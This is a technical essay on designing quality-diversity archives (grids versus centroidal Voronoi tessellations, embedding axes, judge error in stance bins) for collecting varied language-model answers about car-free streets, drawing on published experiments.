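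The cell counts from these experiments do not transfer to text. The maze runs had 40 evaluations per cell even with 5,000 cells, and the walking robot runs had 1,500 per cell with 10,000 cells. At 40 answers per cell, 2,000 answers would allow only 50 cells. The experiments suggest that k, the number of cells, needs no fine tuning, since the fastest gait for an intact robot hardly changed over a thousandfold range of k. A designer could compare 60, 120 and 240 cells in a pilot but would learn little from testing 110 against 120.

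### Where the centres go

The sample points determine which parts of the space get cells. Spreading them evenly treats every part as equally important and equally possible. An alternative for text is to generate a few thousand drafts with the model and place the centres among those.

In *CVT Archives and Chemical Embedding Measures for Multi-Objective Quality Diversity*, Mashak and Schrum (2026) compared a grid with a CVT using molecules for optical devices. Their grid sorted molecules by the number of atoms and the number of bonds, with 20 bins each. Fewer than a fifth of the 400 cells filled, because most combinations of the two numbers are chemically impossible. For the CVT, a neural network turned 10,000 random molecules into lists of ten numbers that reflect chemical similarity, and the program placed 100 centres among those lists. Each of 20 runs started with 50 molecules and made 1,800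 changes, for a total close to the 2,000 answers assumed for car-free streets.

The CVT search filled 91 of its 100 cells. The grid search's molecules filled 52 of those cells when Mashak and Schrum sorted them the same way. They scored each run by how well its best molecules balanced four goals, such as stability and a strong optical response. The median score was 0.0273 for the CVT search and 0.0095 for the grid search. When they sorted both collections into the grid's cells, the CVT search also had the higher total score, 0.065 against 0.034, although its molecules filled fewer cells.

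This is good evidence for the combined changes, but it does not isolate the effect of the CVT. The two searches also had different axes and different numbers of cells, and only one avoided impossible combinations. A grid with better axes, or the same grid without its impossible cells, might have removed much of the difference in results.

Placing centres according to the model's own drafts is particularly risky for contested questions. The procedure puts more centres where drafts are dense. With two axes and many cells, a region with nine times the density of drafts gets about three times as many centres per unit area. Language models cluster around moderate recommendations, so the archive would separate moderate answers finely but group uncompromising ones together. Its coverage would be high because it would have few cells for views the model seldom writes.

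The 2017 comparison by Vassiliades and colleagues includes Cluster-Elites, a method designed to avoid this bias. It pools the stored and new solutions, repeatedly removes the position with the closest neighbours, and uses the rest as centres. The centres then lie where solutions exist, without crowding where they are most common. On the maze it scored 79,573, slightly better than the adjusted grid on the same awkward measure.

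Guo and colleagues take their centres from a reference set of texts and allow the archive to grow. When a new text lies unusually far from every centre, and the archive is below its size limit, the program adds a centre at the text's position. An archive of opinions could similarly add a cell when the first uncompromising answer appears, so that it doesn't have to compete with the nearest moderate one.

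Sampling a space evenly has its own risk, because many different items can end up in the same few cells. *GAVEL* (Todd, Piette and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to evolve the rules of board games. It describes each game by 510 features, most of which are either present or absent, such as a particular way of capturing pieces. In a test with 574 existing games, the games occupied only 48 cells of a 1,500-cell CVT and 68 cells of a 100,000-cell CVT. They occupied 215 cells of a simple grid of about 1,500 cells, whose two axes summarize the 510 features.

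Todd and colleagues blame the even spread of the CVT's centres. Many features go together or exclude each other, so real games occupy a small part of the space, and most of the CVT's cells lay outside it. The grid had different axes, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of cell shape. But a designer who turns a list of values or tones into coordinates also creates mutually exclusive features.

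### Categories have no natural distance

A CVT requires a distance between any two answers. Stance provides one if the designer accepts that its levels may not be equally far apart, but value emphasis and tone do not. The labels give no basis for deciding whether humorous is nearer to urgent or to measured. If the designer numbered the tones from 1 to 4, the program would treat the first as three times as far from the fourth as from the second, only because the designer listed them in that order.

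The usual remedy is one-hot encoding, which gives each category its own coordinate, set to 1 if the category applies and 0 otherwise. Measured becomes (1, 0, 0, 0) and urgent becomes (0, 1, 0, 0). The squared distance between any two different tones is then 2. This avoids an arbitrary order but makes all tones equally different, even though a reader might find measured and conciliatory answers very similar.

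The designer also has to decide how much a change of tone matters compared with a change of stance. Suppose stance runs from 0 to 1 and each tone has its own coordinate, set to 1 for the answer's tone and 0 for the others. The squared distance is then 1 between total opposition and total support but 2 between any two tones, so an urgent attack on car-free streets is closer to an urgent defence of them than to a measured attack. Multiplying the tone coordinates by about 0.18 would make a change of tone count the same as one step on a five-level stance scale. No measurement supports 0.18 over 0.1 or 0.5, but the choice determines which answers compete.

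Guo and colleagues had to make this kind of choice for programs. They combine two numbers that summarize a program's meaning with explicit features, including its length and a one-hot label for one of four approaches, such as iterative or recursive. The squared distance between two programs is

0.6 × (squared distance in meaning) + 0.4 × (squared distance in explicit features).

A different approach therefore adds 0.4 × 2 = 0.8, whereas the difference between the shortest and longest programs adds only 0.4.

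They chose the weight of 0.6 after testing how it affected the search. Using both kinds of feature gave 41% coverage, compared with 34% for meaning alone and 31% for the explicit features alone. However, changing the weights also changes the cells, and the paper does not mention sorting the results into a common set of cells. Performance varied by less than 5% when they raised or lowered each setting by a fifth, but this is little evidence about the effect of larger changes. Search performance also cannot show whether the weights match the differences a reader would notice.

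A different distance formula does not solve the problem with categories, which arises earlier, when the designer turns labels into numbers. Vassiliades and colleagues compared straight-line distance with a version that gives less weight to large differences on single axes, and found no significant difference in how well the archives worked when mazes were blocked or legs were missing. However, all their axes were numerical.

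One-hot encoding also creates impossible positions. Six values and four tones need ten coordinates, which can be filled with zeros and ones in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways, but only 24 of these have exactly one value and one tone. Sampling points evenly over all ten coordinates would mostly produce centres for answers that cannot exist, such as one that is half urgent and half humorous and gives priority to three values at once.

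The designer can avoid this by sampling only valid combinations, but the CVT then adds little. If 120 centres cover the 24 combinations and a stance axis from 0 to 1, the best arrangement gives each combination five evenly spaced centres, which is the original grid. A CVT that starts from random positions will usually not reach this arrangement. On average, about three of the 24 combinations would start with two centres or fewer, while others would have eight or more. The later steps would not correct the imbalance, because each sample point is closer to any centre with the same value and tone than to any centre that differs in either. Strong and weak opposition might then have separate cells in measured answers about access but share a cell in urgent answers about fairness.

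A grid needs no distances at all, only labels. *DéjàQ*, for instance, treats every axis as categorical and looks up the matching cell.

### Two to four axes of answers

The main benefit of a CVT in the robot experiments was control over the number of cells, and a grid with few axes already offers most of that control. If the budget supports 200 cells, a grid with six values, four tones and eight stance levels has 192, and a CVT would add eight more.

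A fourth axis widens the gaps between possible grid sizes. Adding five reading levels makes the grid's size a multiple of 120, so a budget of 330 cells allows 240, with only two stance levels. Two reading levels and six stance levels would give 288 cells. A grid with four ordered axes and no categories could have 320 (5 × 4 × 4 × 4). A CVT could use all 330, but the designer would give up readable labels for a few extra cells.

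A grid cell has a label that describes what belongs there, such as "weak support, access, measured tone". A CVT cell is identified only by the coordinates of its centre, perhaps a stance of 0.62 and an urgency of 0.31, and its edges depend on the neighbouring centres. The introductory chapter *Quality-Diversity Optimization* lists simplicity and a map that people can inspect by eye among the advantages of grids.

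- **Finding answers.** A reader can ask for the best measured argument for weak support. To compare tones, the reader can hold the stance and value fixed, which is impossible if each CVT cell covers a different range of stances.
- **Filling gaps.** The program can name an empty cell in a prompt. A CVT program would have to translate coordinates into words first, and a model may not write noticeably different answers for stances of 0.62 and 0.68.
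- **Checking the judge.** Two people can discuss whether an answer is urgent. They cannot tell by reading it which of 120 centres is nearest.
- **Removing contradictions.** A designer can spot and delete cells whose labels contradict each other.

A CVT's slanted boundaries can also put two answers with the same stance in cells centred on different stances because one answer is slightly more urgent. An error by the judge on one axis can therefore change how an answer appears to the reader on another. This doesn't happen in a grid, where an answer's urgency has no effect on its stance bin.

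A CVT also adds little when the judge gives only labels. If three axes have five levels each, every answer lands on one of 125 positions, so a CVT with 500 cells would have at least 375 empty cells however many answers the model wrote. To fill more of them, the judge would have to give finer ratings, such as a stance from 0 to 100, and small differences in those ratings would have to reflect real differences between answers.

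A mixed design needs no distances between categories. The program keeps the 24 combinations of value and tone as a grid and builds a small CVT within each one, using ordered axes such as stance and reading level. With 330 cells, each combination would get 13 centres. A plain 4 × 3 grid of stance and reading level already provides 12 labelled cells, so the mixed design is worthwhile only if answers within a combination are spread so irregularly that bins would divide them badly.

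A CVT is more useful when nobody has to read its cells. If the search and the reader use different archives, the program could choose parents from a CVT over several numerical ratings, such as stance, urgency, reading level and amount of evidence, while the reader still sees a labelled grid. The designer could then set the number of parents exactly. But *Soft Quality-Diversity Optimization* points out that even when the number of cells is fixed, their volume grows with the number of axes, so adding ratings would make each cell broader.

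## What a fixed number of cells costs when axes multiply

Adding axes to a CVT without adding cells does not change how many answers compete for each cell. If 2,000 answers spread evenly over 100 cells, each cell receives 20, whether the archive has two axes or eight. With more axes, however, the 20 answers in a cell differ more from one another, and the archive still keeps only one of them.

### Equivalent bins per axis

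If k cells divide d axes equally finely, each axis has the equivalent of

k^(1/d)

bins. On two axes, 100 cells amount to a 10 × 10 grid. On eight axes they are too few even to cut every axis in half, which would take 2⁸ = 256.

| Axes | Equivalent bins per axis, 100 cells | Share of each axis a cell spans | Average gap between rivals on a 0–10 scale | Cells needed for ten bins per axis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
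| 2 | 10 | 10% | 0.3 | 100 |
| 4 | 3.2 | 32% | 1.1 | 10,000 |
| 8 | 1.8 | 56% | 1.9 | 100 million |

The average gaps assume box-shaped cells with answers spread evenly inside them. Two random answers from the whole space differ by an average of 3.3 points per axis. With eight axes, two answers competing for the same cell differ by more than half that much on average. A cell that spans 5.6 points of stance can hold both a mild objection to car-free streets, at 3, and a firm defence of them, at 8. If the defence is better written, the archive drops the objection.

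Adding cells does little to increase the number of bins per axis. With eight equally divided axes, going from 100 cells to 10,000 raises it from 1.8 to 3.2. The designer can give one axis more bins, but the others then get fewer. If 100 cells are split into five stance levels, each level has 20 cells for the other seven axes, or about 1.5 bins per axis.

A fixed number of cells gives finer resolution when axes are correlated. If eight ratings vary only as much as three independent ones would, 100 cells give the equivalent of 4.6 bins on each of the three. This probably explains how Vassiliades and colleagues could use 1,000 axes in their maze with only 5,000 cells. The formula gives 1.01 bins per axis, yet the archives still contained controllers for all 16 routes, and coverage was 36%, compared with 40% for 20 axes. The 1,000 axes were the robot's coordinates at 500 moments. Each coordinate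 could change by only about 12 units from one moment to the next, in an arena 1,000 units wide, so most of the axes nearly repeated others.

Axes for text may overlap much less. Guo and colleagues sort stories into 512 cells along five axes: two numbers that summarize meaning, plus sentiment, formality and readability. This is the equivalent of 3.5 bins per axis. The meaning numbers and the three named features shared only about 11% of their information, which they count as a strength because independent axes distinguish more kinds of story. But with the number of cells capped, more kinds of story also compete for each cell.

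### Distortion

Broad cells do the most harm when the space is distorted, meaning that many different solutions land in a small region of it. For example, a search for pictures of hikers may easily find people dressed for warm weather but rarely anyone dressed for the cold. Language models tend to give moderate recommendations, so answers similarly crowd into a small part of a stance axis.

Tjanaka, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Discount Model Search for Quality Diversity Optimization in High-Dimensional Measure Spaces*, measured how distortion affects CMA-MAE, the algorithm that keeps a slowly rising threshold for each cell. They ran it on the linear projection benchmark with two axes and with ten, using 10,000 cells both times, which gives 100 bins per axis with two axes and the equivalent of 2.5 with ten. Early on, many of the 540 solutions sampled in each round landed in separate cells,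 but the number of different cells fell as the search reached more distorted areas. With ten axes it fell to about 30, an average of 18 solutions per cell. The benchmark deliberately sends most solutions to the centre of the space, so these numbers do not carry over to text.

CMA-MAE stalls when many solutions fall into the same cell, as it did in coarse grids. Equally good solutions in a cell have the same threshold, so the algorithm ranks them equally even when some are closer to unexplored regions.

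Discount Model Search replaces the separate thresholds with a neural network that takes a solution's position on the axes and outputs a threshold for that exact position. Suppose two answers in the same cell both score 8. The network outputs a threshold of 6 for the first and 3 for the second because earlier answers clustered around the first. Their improvements over these thresholds are 2 and 5, so the search moves towards the second.

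After each round, the program trains the network on the new solutions and on the centres of some empty cells. If a new solution beat its threshold, the training target is a mix of the old threshold and the solution's score, as in CMA-MAE. Otherwise the target is the network's current output. For empty cells, the target is the lowest possible score. Training without the empty cells led to arbitrary thresholds in unexplored regions, and performance dropped.

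The table shows average coverage over 20 runs on one version of the benchmark.

| Axes | Discount Model Search | CMA-MAE | MAP-Elites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 96% | 81% | 51% |
| 10 | 89% | 7% | 2% |
| 20 | 96% | 9% | 36% |
| 50 | 87% | 24% | 41% |

MAP-Elites filled far more cells with 50 axes than with ten, so adding axes does not always increase distortion. Each solution in this benchmark consists of 100 numbers, and with 50 axes, each axis probably summarizes fewer of them, so high and low values cancel out less often.

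Discount Model Search helps fill broad cells but does not make them narrower. The archive keeps only one solution per cell, so the objection to car-free streets and the defence of them would still compete for the same cell.

Applying the method to text would require several changes:

- **Solutions made of numbers.** Like CMA-MAE, the method needs numerical parameters and a square table of how they vary together. For the prompt embeddings of Guo and colleagues, which have about 32,000 numbers each, that table would have a billion entries. Guo and colleagues avoid this table by adding random noise of the same strength to every number.
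- **A network that can process text.** Tjanaka and colleagues suggest a transformer, the type of network behind current language models.
- **Centres and a distance.** They propose using the designer's own examples as centres. With 200 public comments on car-free streets, the archive would keep the best answer that is closer to a given comment than to any other. The designer would still need a distance that reflects the differences readers care about.
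- **A much larger budget.** The benchmark runs lasted 10,000 rounds, or 5.4 million solutions at 540 per round. A budget of 2,000 answers would last less than four rounds.

Using examples as centres does not guarantee that the search can reach them. Tjanaka and colleagues used 10,000 landscape photographs as centres and searched for portraits of hikers who would suit each landscape. Discount Model Search filled 377 cells (3.77%), and CMA-MAE filled 1.56%. Two versions of MAP-Elites filled 5% to 7%, but with images far outside the range the image generator had learned to produce. In an easier task, arranging triangles to resemble 1,000 pictures of clothing, Discount Model Search filled 72% of the cells and CMA-MAE 64%.

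### Embeddings as axes

An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Ishida and colleagues use embeddings of 512 numbers. If each number became an axis, the designer would not have to name any. The archive might also capture new points that stance, value and tone miss, such as the first mention of permits for disabled drivers. A grid would be unworkable, because even two bins per axis would make more than 10¹⁵⁴ cells. A CVT with 120 cells is easy to build, but it is hard to know where to put the centres.

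Suppose real answers occupy half the range of every axis. They then fill a quarter of a two-axis space, 6% of a four-axis space and 0.4% of an eight-axis space. If the designer spreads 100 centres evenly through the space, about 25 lie among the real answers when there are two axes, six when there are four, and probably none when there are eight. Every answer goes to its nearest centre, so all the answers compete for a few cells while the rest stay empty. The designer cannot simply add cells to compensate, because nobody knows in advance how much of the space real answers occupy.

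Anne, Syrkis and colleagues (2025) ran into this problem with videos in *Adversarial Coevolutionary Illumination with Generational Adversarial MAP-Elites*. Their method evolves the two sides of a contest in turn and sorts contestants by an embedding of 2,560 numbers computed from video frames. In a test with simulated wrestling robots, the robots filled an average of only 4.6 of the 20 fixed CVT cells in each archive.

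One remedy is to place the centres among realistic points, as Vassiliades and colleagues did with their maze paths. They chose each position from those the robot could reach from the positions already chosen, and they call this sampling a key factor in reaching 1,000 axes. They also warn that a centroidal Voronoi tessellation (CVT) is probably not the best choice if the limits of the space are unknown or most combinations are impossible.

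No comparable rule describes which lists of 512 numbers could come from a sensible answer about car-free streets, so the sample must contain real texts. The model's own drafts would cluster the centres around moderate positions. Public comments would spread them more widely, although people who write to the council are not typical residents.

Many builders compress the embedding before dividing it into cells. Mashak and Schrum reduced 768 numbers per molecule to ten, and Guo and colleagues reduced 768 per text to two. For a fixed number of cells, fewer axes allow more bins on each, but compression discards differences. Anne and colleagues projected their video embeddings onto two axes to measure coverage, and kept 32% of the variation in a battle game and about 20% in wrestling. If an archive used such a projection, two answers that differed only in the discarded part would fall in the same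 cell and compete for it.

Distances also become more alike as axes multiply. If points are spread evenly and independently along every axis, the standard deviation of the distance between two random points is 48% of the average with two axes, 21% with eight and 2.6% with 512. With many axes, a new answer would be almost as close to many other centres as to the nearest one, and a slight rewording could move it to a different cell. The numbers in an embedding are not independent, so real distances should vary more than this. Vassiliades and colleagues tested an alternative distance formula in the maze, and it made no significant difference even with 1,000 axes.

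Anne and colleagues use cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two embeddings regardless of their lengths. If all the embeddings and centres have length 1, the nearest centre is the same as with Euclidean distance, because the squared distance between two of them is 2 − 2 × their cosine similarity.

### Archives without fixed cells

Anne and colleagues use an archive whose centres move as the search finds new solutions. Each new solution becomes a centre until the archive reaches its maximum size. After that, a new solution becomes a centre only if it is further from its nearest centre than the two closest centres are from each other, and it replaces one of that pair. Otherwise it competes on quality with the elite of its cell.

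Suppose an archive has room for three answers, with centres at stances of 4, 5 and 7. An answer arrives with a stance of 1. It is 3 points from its nearest centre, and the closest pair of centres is only 1 point apart, so the new answer becomes a centre. The program drops the centre at 5, along with the elite stored there, because 5 is closer to the remaining centres than 4 is. The program doesn't compare quality in this step, so a poor answer at 1 can displace an excellent one at 5.

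In the wrestling test, the growing archive covered 38.8% of a common grid, compared with 30.8% for the fixed CVT, and the best robots were about equally good. Each method had only three runs, and the common grid was the two-axis projection that kept about 20% of the variation. The designer still has to set the maximum number of cells. Anne and colleagues argue that this choice matters less than in a fixed CVT because the archive always fills its cells, but acknowledge that a better-chosen number of cells might have closed the gap. Vassiliades and colleagues' earlier Cluster-Elites method raised the number gradually, from 50 centres to about 5,000. A text archive could also start with a few broad cells and add more as answers accumulate.

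*Dominated Novelty Search* uses no cells. It gives each solution a survival score equal to its average distance from the nearest few solutions of higher quality, and the best solution gets an infinite score. It then keeps the solutions with the highest scores, up to a fixed number, so a solution can survive if it is good or if it is very different from the solutions that are better.

Suppose that there is room for two of these three answers, and that the survival score uses only the single nearest better answer.

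| Stance | Quality | Distance from nearest better answer |
|---|---|---|
| 4.9 | 9 | None is better |
| 5.1 | 8 | 0.2 |
| 8.0 | 5 | 2.9 |

The program keeps the answers at 4.9 and 8.0. A grid with a boundary at 5 would keep the answers at 4.9 and 5.1, which are nearly identical, and lose the one at 8.0, the only clearly supportive answer.

In ten runs per task, the method significantly beat MAP-Elites on two of three robot-walking tasks. The methods performed about equally well on the third, where the robot's final position provided two axes that suited a grid. The method also beat MAP-Elites in a maze at every number of axes tested, and it outperformed the other methods when a model learned the axes during the search. The designer must still choose how many solutions to keep and how many better neighbours to count, although the paper describes the method as needing no predefined parameters.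 An archive of text answers would also need a minimum quality score, because otherwise a rambling, off-topic answer could keep its place when no better answer resembles it.

Ishida and colleagues use a language model to judge novelty. The embedding only selects the three neighbours that the language model compares with each new recommendation, so it matters less if distances reflect meaning poorly. When they switched embedding models, the measured diversity of one archive rose from about 0.32 to 0.52, while its size hardly changed. Older archives that admit any solution beyond a set distance would need a new threshold after such a switch.

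The archive has no maximum size, so its resolution depends on what the judge counts as novel. With the same judge and 1,000 evaluations per run, the final archives averaged 82 entries for customers who might buy an online course and 789 for research papers that might interest an AI startup. Papers may offer more distinct reasons for a recommendation. But to reach 789 entries, more than three quarters of the new recommendations must have entered as novel, without having to beat an existing entry. The full method usually produced better recommendations than two simpler versions, but all three used the same admission rule, so the experiments do not show whether the rule works better than fixed cells. The designer has to choose the number of neighbours, the embedding model, the judge and the instructions that define novelty. A run of 1,000 evaluations cost between $13 and $62.

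### Keeping a few named axes

The best evidence against named axes comes from the battle game of Anne and colleagues. One version of their method sorted strategies by two hand-picked properties, the health remaining and the length of the battle. It found less varied strategies than the version with the video embedding, and its best ones were significantly weaker in a tournament. The embedding also supplied the measure of variety, so that comparison favours it, but the tournament result does not have this problem. A third version recorded the positions of the units in 2,560 numbers, as many as the embedding, and it also did worse. The embedding's advantage therefore came from what its numbers captured rather than how many there were, and two better-chosen properties might also have captured more.

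For a contested question, stance is much closer to what the reader wants to know than remaining health is to a general's strategy. Named axes also keep gaps visible. A growing archive fills its cells even when answers are missing, and neither of the other two methods has a list of the answers it should contain.

The robot results are also less discouraging for a grid than they look. *Dominated Novelty Search* had its clearest advantages where many cells were unreachable or there were many axes. Once the designer deletes the contradictory cells, a grid with three named axes is more like the task on which *Dominated Novelty Search* and MAP-Elites performed about equally well.

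The number of named axes still has to stay small. If an archive can fill 330 cells, it has the equivalent of 6.9 bins per axis with three axes, 4.3 with four, 3.2 with five and 2.1 with eight. Before adding an axis for a property, the designer should ask whether readers would miss an answer that was replaced by one differing only in that property. If not, the judge can record the property as a label that readers use to filter the archive. A label takes up no cells, but it doesn't protect unusual answers from being replaced.

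New reasons are hard to turn into an axis, but the designer can preserve them by letting a cell hold more than one answer. Mashak and Schrum do this with molecules, keeping each one unless another in the same cell is at least as good on all four goals and better on at least one. In a text archive, the judge could check whether a losing answer makes an argument that the elite lacks and, if it does, keep both, with a limit of perhaps three answers per cell. The clumsy answer that first mentions permits for disabled drivers would then stay in the archive beside a more fluent one with the same stance, value and tone. This would at most triple the number of stored answers without changing the 120 labels. The extra answers would require more judge calls, and each stored answer would be used as a parent less often.

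## How many levels of stance a judge can tell apart

An archive can have 20 stance bins even if its judge can reliably tell only five positions apart, but the judge's error still limits how finely stance can be measured. When bins are narrower than that error, chance often decides which of two similar answers counts as more supportive, so the extra bins reflect noise rather than real differences in stance.

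### How often answers land in the wrong bin

Suppose every answer about car-free streets has a true stance between 0 (total opposition) and 1 (total support), which could be defined as the average placement by many careful readers. The judge's rating is this true stance plus an error. The simplest model assumes that errors are normally distributed with mean zero and the same standard deviation, σ, everywhere on the scale. It also assumes that true stances are spread evenly within each bin.

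An answer at a distance x from an edge of its bin crosses that edge with probability 1 − Φ(x/σ), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. An inner bin of width w has two edges. Averaging over all positions in the bin gives the share of its answers that land elsewhere:

(2/w) ∫₀ʷ [1 − Φ(x/σ)] dx.

If r stands for w/σ and φ for the height of the bell curve, this equals

2[1 − Φ(r)] + (2/r)[φ(0) − φ(r)].

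Let σ be 0.05. With 20 equal bins, each bin is 0.05 wide, so r is 1 and the share is 0.317 + 0.314, or 63%. With five bins, r is 4 and the share is 20%. The table gives the share for other values of σ.

| Equal bins | σ = 0.025 | σ = 0.05 | σ = 0.10 | σ = 0.14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6% | 12% | 24% | 33% |
| 5 | 10% | 20% | 39% | 51% |
| 7 | 14% | 28% | 51% | 62% |
| 10 | 20% | 39% | 63% | 73% |
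| 20 | 39% | 63% | 80% | 86% |

As long as bins are at least twice as wide as the error σ, the share of answers placed in the wrong bin is close to 0.8 × σ × the number of bins. Halving σ therefore allows about twice as many bins for the same share of misplaced answers. The two end bins have only one edge that answers can cross, so half as many of their answers are misplaced.

With σ at 0.05, almost every mistake is off by only one bin when there are five bins, but 15% of answers land two or more bins away when there are 20. Mistakes on other axes add to this. If the judge gets stance right 80% of the time, and value and tone 90% of the time each, only 65% of answers reach the right cell, assuming the mistakes are independent.

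The model overestimates the judge's accuracy if answers cluster near a bin edge, because an answer exactly on an edge has at least an even chance of being put in the wrong bin. This is one reason to choose unequal bins.

### What the 2023 human study tested

*Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* divided its opinion archive into 20 sentiment bins, and its human study is the closest published check on an axis that fine. The study took five texts from each of 28 experiments on opinions and stories. Six annotators, all co-authors or colleagues, worked without knowing which method had produced each text. Two of them labelled each one, giving 280 annotations.

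The annotators chose one of the two ends of the axis, such as positive or negative, or a neutral category. To compare these labels with the judge's 20-level ratings, the researchers merged bins 0 to 8 into one end, bins 9 and 10 into neutral, and bins 11 to 19 into the other end.

| Comparison | Agreement |
|---|---|
| One annotator with the other | 73% |
| Judge with an annotator | 73% |
| Judge with both annotators, where they agreed | 82% |
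| The same, where neither chose neutral | 95% |

The judge's labels therefore matched a person's about as often as two people's labels matched each other. The last two figures exclude texts that people found hard to label, but an archive has to place those texts too.

The study gives almost no evidence about whether the judge can tell neighbouring bins apart. Texts in bins 0 and 8 count as the same category, and the researchers aimed to take texts from bins 0, 6, 9, 13 and 19, which are at least three bins apart. The judge would agree with people on the category about 73% of the time even if their placements differed from its own with a standard deviation of 0.2, or four bins. With a standard deviation of 0.05, they would agree 92% of the time. These figures assume that the bins were equal and that people's idea of neutral matched bins 9 and 10. The real bins were unequal, and people may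 well call more texts neutral than the judge does. So 0.2 is not an estimate of the error, but the study can't rule out an error that large.

The results support three categories for that 2023 judge, with neutral the least certain.

### Graded stance in newer studies

A more recent test used the five stance levels proposed for car-free streets. In *Argument Collapse*, Kim and colleagues had a Gemini 3 model label essays from strong opposition to strong support. One author independently labelled 20 of the essays and agreed with the model on 70% of them. Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for chance agreement, was 0.625. With only 20 essays, the true agreement rate could plausibly be from 48% to 85%.

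If the essays were spread evenly across the scale, 70% agreement on five levels would correspond to a difference of about 0.1 between the author's ratings and the model's. A judge with an error that large would misplace 39% of the answers that belong in an inner bin with five levels, and 80% with 20. If the author and the model were equally inaccurate, each would have an error of only about 0.07.

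The model agreed with people 93% of the time on whether two arguments overlap, but only with four levels merged into two. With all four levels, it matched the two annotators on only 69% and 63% of pairs. Merging always makes agreement easier, but the annotators' kappa with each other also rose, from 0.61 to 0.80, so much of the disagreement was about degree.

A judge's scores can correlate closely with expert ratings and still put many answers in the wrong bin. *Comparative Insights from 12 Machine Learning Models in Extracting Economic Ideology* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.97 between expert ratings and the economic positions GPT-4o assigned to whole manifestos. If true stances cover the scale evenly, that correlation leaves an error of about 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1, which would misplace 28% of answers with five bins and 73% with 20.

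Manifestos are also long, while an archive has to place a single short answer, and this difference can matter a lot. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), people and language models rated 300 samples of chatbot behaviour for traits such as deference. For single samples, the correlation between human and model ratings ranged from 0.14 to 0.60, depending on the trait. Human and model ratings agreed much better when averaged over many samples from the same chatbot. Stance is probably easier to rate than deference, but accurate averages don't ensure that each answer is placed in the right cell.

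A designer can estimate σ before choosing the bins. Several readers place 50 varied answers on a scale from 0 to 100, and the judge rates the same answers. The standard deviation of the differences between the judge's ratings and the readers', divided by 100, estimates σ, though it also includes some of the readers' own error. With 50 answers, the estimate is precise to within about 20%, which is enough to choose between five levels and ten. A large average difference means the judge's ratings are biased toward one side, which the designer should correct separately.

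### Longer scales

Giving the judge more numbers to choose from does not necessarily make its ratings finer. In a survey experiment by Preston and Colman (2000), people rated shops and restaurants on scales with 2 to 11 options and on one with 101. Scales with two to four options did worst, and results improved up to about seven options. With more than ten, people's repeated ratings tended to be less consistent. These people rated their own experiences, which is a different task from judging how strongly somebody else's text supports a policy.

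In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared how twelve graduate students and six models rated 150 items for properties such as quality, similarity and toxicity. The raters used scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. The agreement figures below are intraclass correlations, which reach 1 only when two sets of scores are identical.

| Scale | Agreement between average human and average model | Average difference, as a share of the scale |
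|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.853 | 0.111 |
| 0–10 | 0.805 | 0.122 |
| 0–100 | 0.840 | 0.115 |

The shortest scale did best overall, though the differences were small and 0–10 did best on one set of open-ended answers. Raters could use fractions on every scale, so the experiment tested the effect of a scale's range, not how many levels it had.

The size of the differences matters more for an archive. If the differences are normally distributed around zero, an average absolute difference of 0.111 corresponds to a σ of about 0.14. Even on a scale of only five levels, that would misplace half the answers that belong in an inner bin. For normative questions, the set closest to contested questions, the average difference was 0.095, which gives a σ of about 0.12. Single models did worse than the panel, with average differences from 0.135 for GPT-4o to 0.217 for a small Mistral model. All six models are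 now old, and few of the items resemble a clear statement for or against a policy, so a current judge of stance should do better.

In *Same Judgment, Different Scores* (2026), Kim, Kim and colleagues had GPT-5-mini grade the same answers on 13 scales and converted every score to a range of 0 to 100. Of these scores, 14.2% differed by more than 10 points from the same answer's score on the 0–5 scale. Rounding to whole numbers on the 0–5 scale can explain a shift of only about 10 points. On an axis with 20 equal bins, a shift of more than 10 points moves an answer by at least two bins.

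Unusual endpoints did more harm than the length of the scale. A scale from 0.74 to 1.48 moved 24% of scores by more than 10 points. On a test of following instructions, the figures were 20.0% for 0–10, 24.2% for 0–100 and 20.7% for 0–1,000. Stronger judges were generally more robust. The scores measured quality rather than stance, but the result is a good reason to keep the judge's scale fixed throughout a search.

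Language models also tend to use only a few of the available numbers. In *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs*, Licht, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) asked models to score political texts from 1 to 9. A Llama model gave most campaign advertisements either 1 or 8 for negativity. Scores are especially likely to bunch on a scale of 0 to 100, where models favour multiples of five and ten. If a judge uses only 11 different numbers, at least nine of 20 bins will stay empty, however varied the answers are.

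Licht and colleagues reduced the bunching by averaging the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model assigned to each. If a judge gives 7 a probability of 60% and 6 a probability of 40%, the rating becomes 6.6 instead of 7. Worked examples in the prompt usually improved the ranking of texts as well. The typical error against scores derived from human comparisons still ranged from 0.13 to 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. Some judges with large errors ranked the texts well, so part of the error came from how they used the scale, and better-placed boundaries could remove some of it.

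*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) tested the number of levels more directly, by measuring how often judges gave the better of two answers the higher score. On one benchmark, a small Llama model's average score, weighted by the probability it gave each level, picked the better answer 79.3% of the time with either 9 levels or 99. Its most likely score did so about 72% of the time on either scale. On another benchmark, going from 9 levels to 99 raised the accuracy of the most likely score by about three points, but it was still six points below that of the average.

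It therefore makes sense to ask the judge for a rating on a familiar scale, average the possible ratings weighted by the probability the judge gives each one, and sort the result into fewer bins than the scale has numbers. Some model providers don't reveal enough probabilities for this, but the program can average several ratings instead.

### How a misplaced answer keeps its cell

A survey can tolerate some wrong labels because the errors partly cancel out when the labels are averaged. MAP-Elites keeps only the best-scoring answer in each cell, so a single misplaced answer can displace every correctly placed one in that cell if it scores higher.

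Suppose a polished answer in mild support of car-free streets scores 9, but the judge misclassifies it as weak opposition. If genuine weak opposition seldom scores above 8, the misplaced answer keeps that cell. The standard algorithm never rates a stored answer again, so the mistake isn't corrected, and a reader who looks up the case for weak opposition finds an argument for the other side. *Extract-QD Framework* (Flageat, Huber and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example from robotics, in which a faulty sensor misreads a four-legged gait as three-legged and no real three-legged gait is fast enough to replace it.

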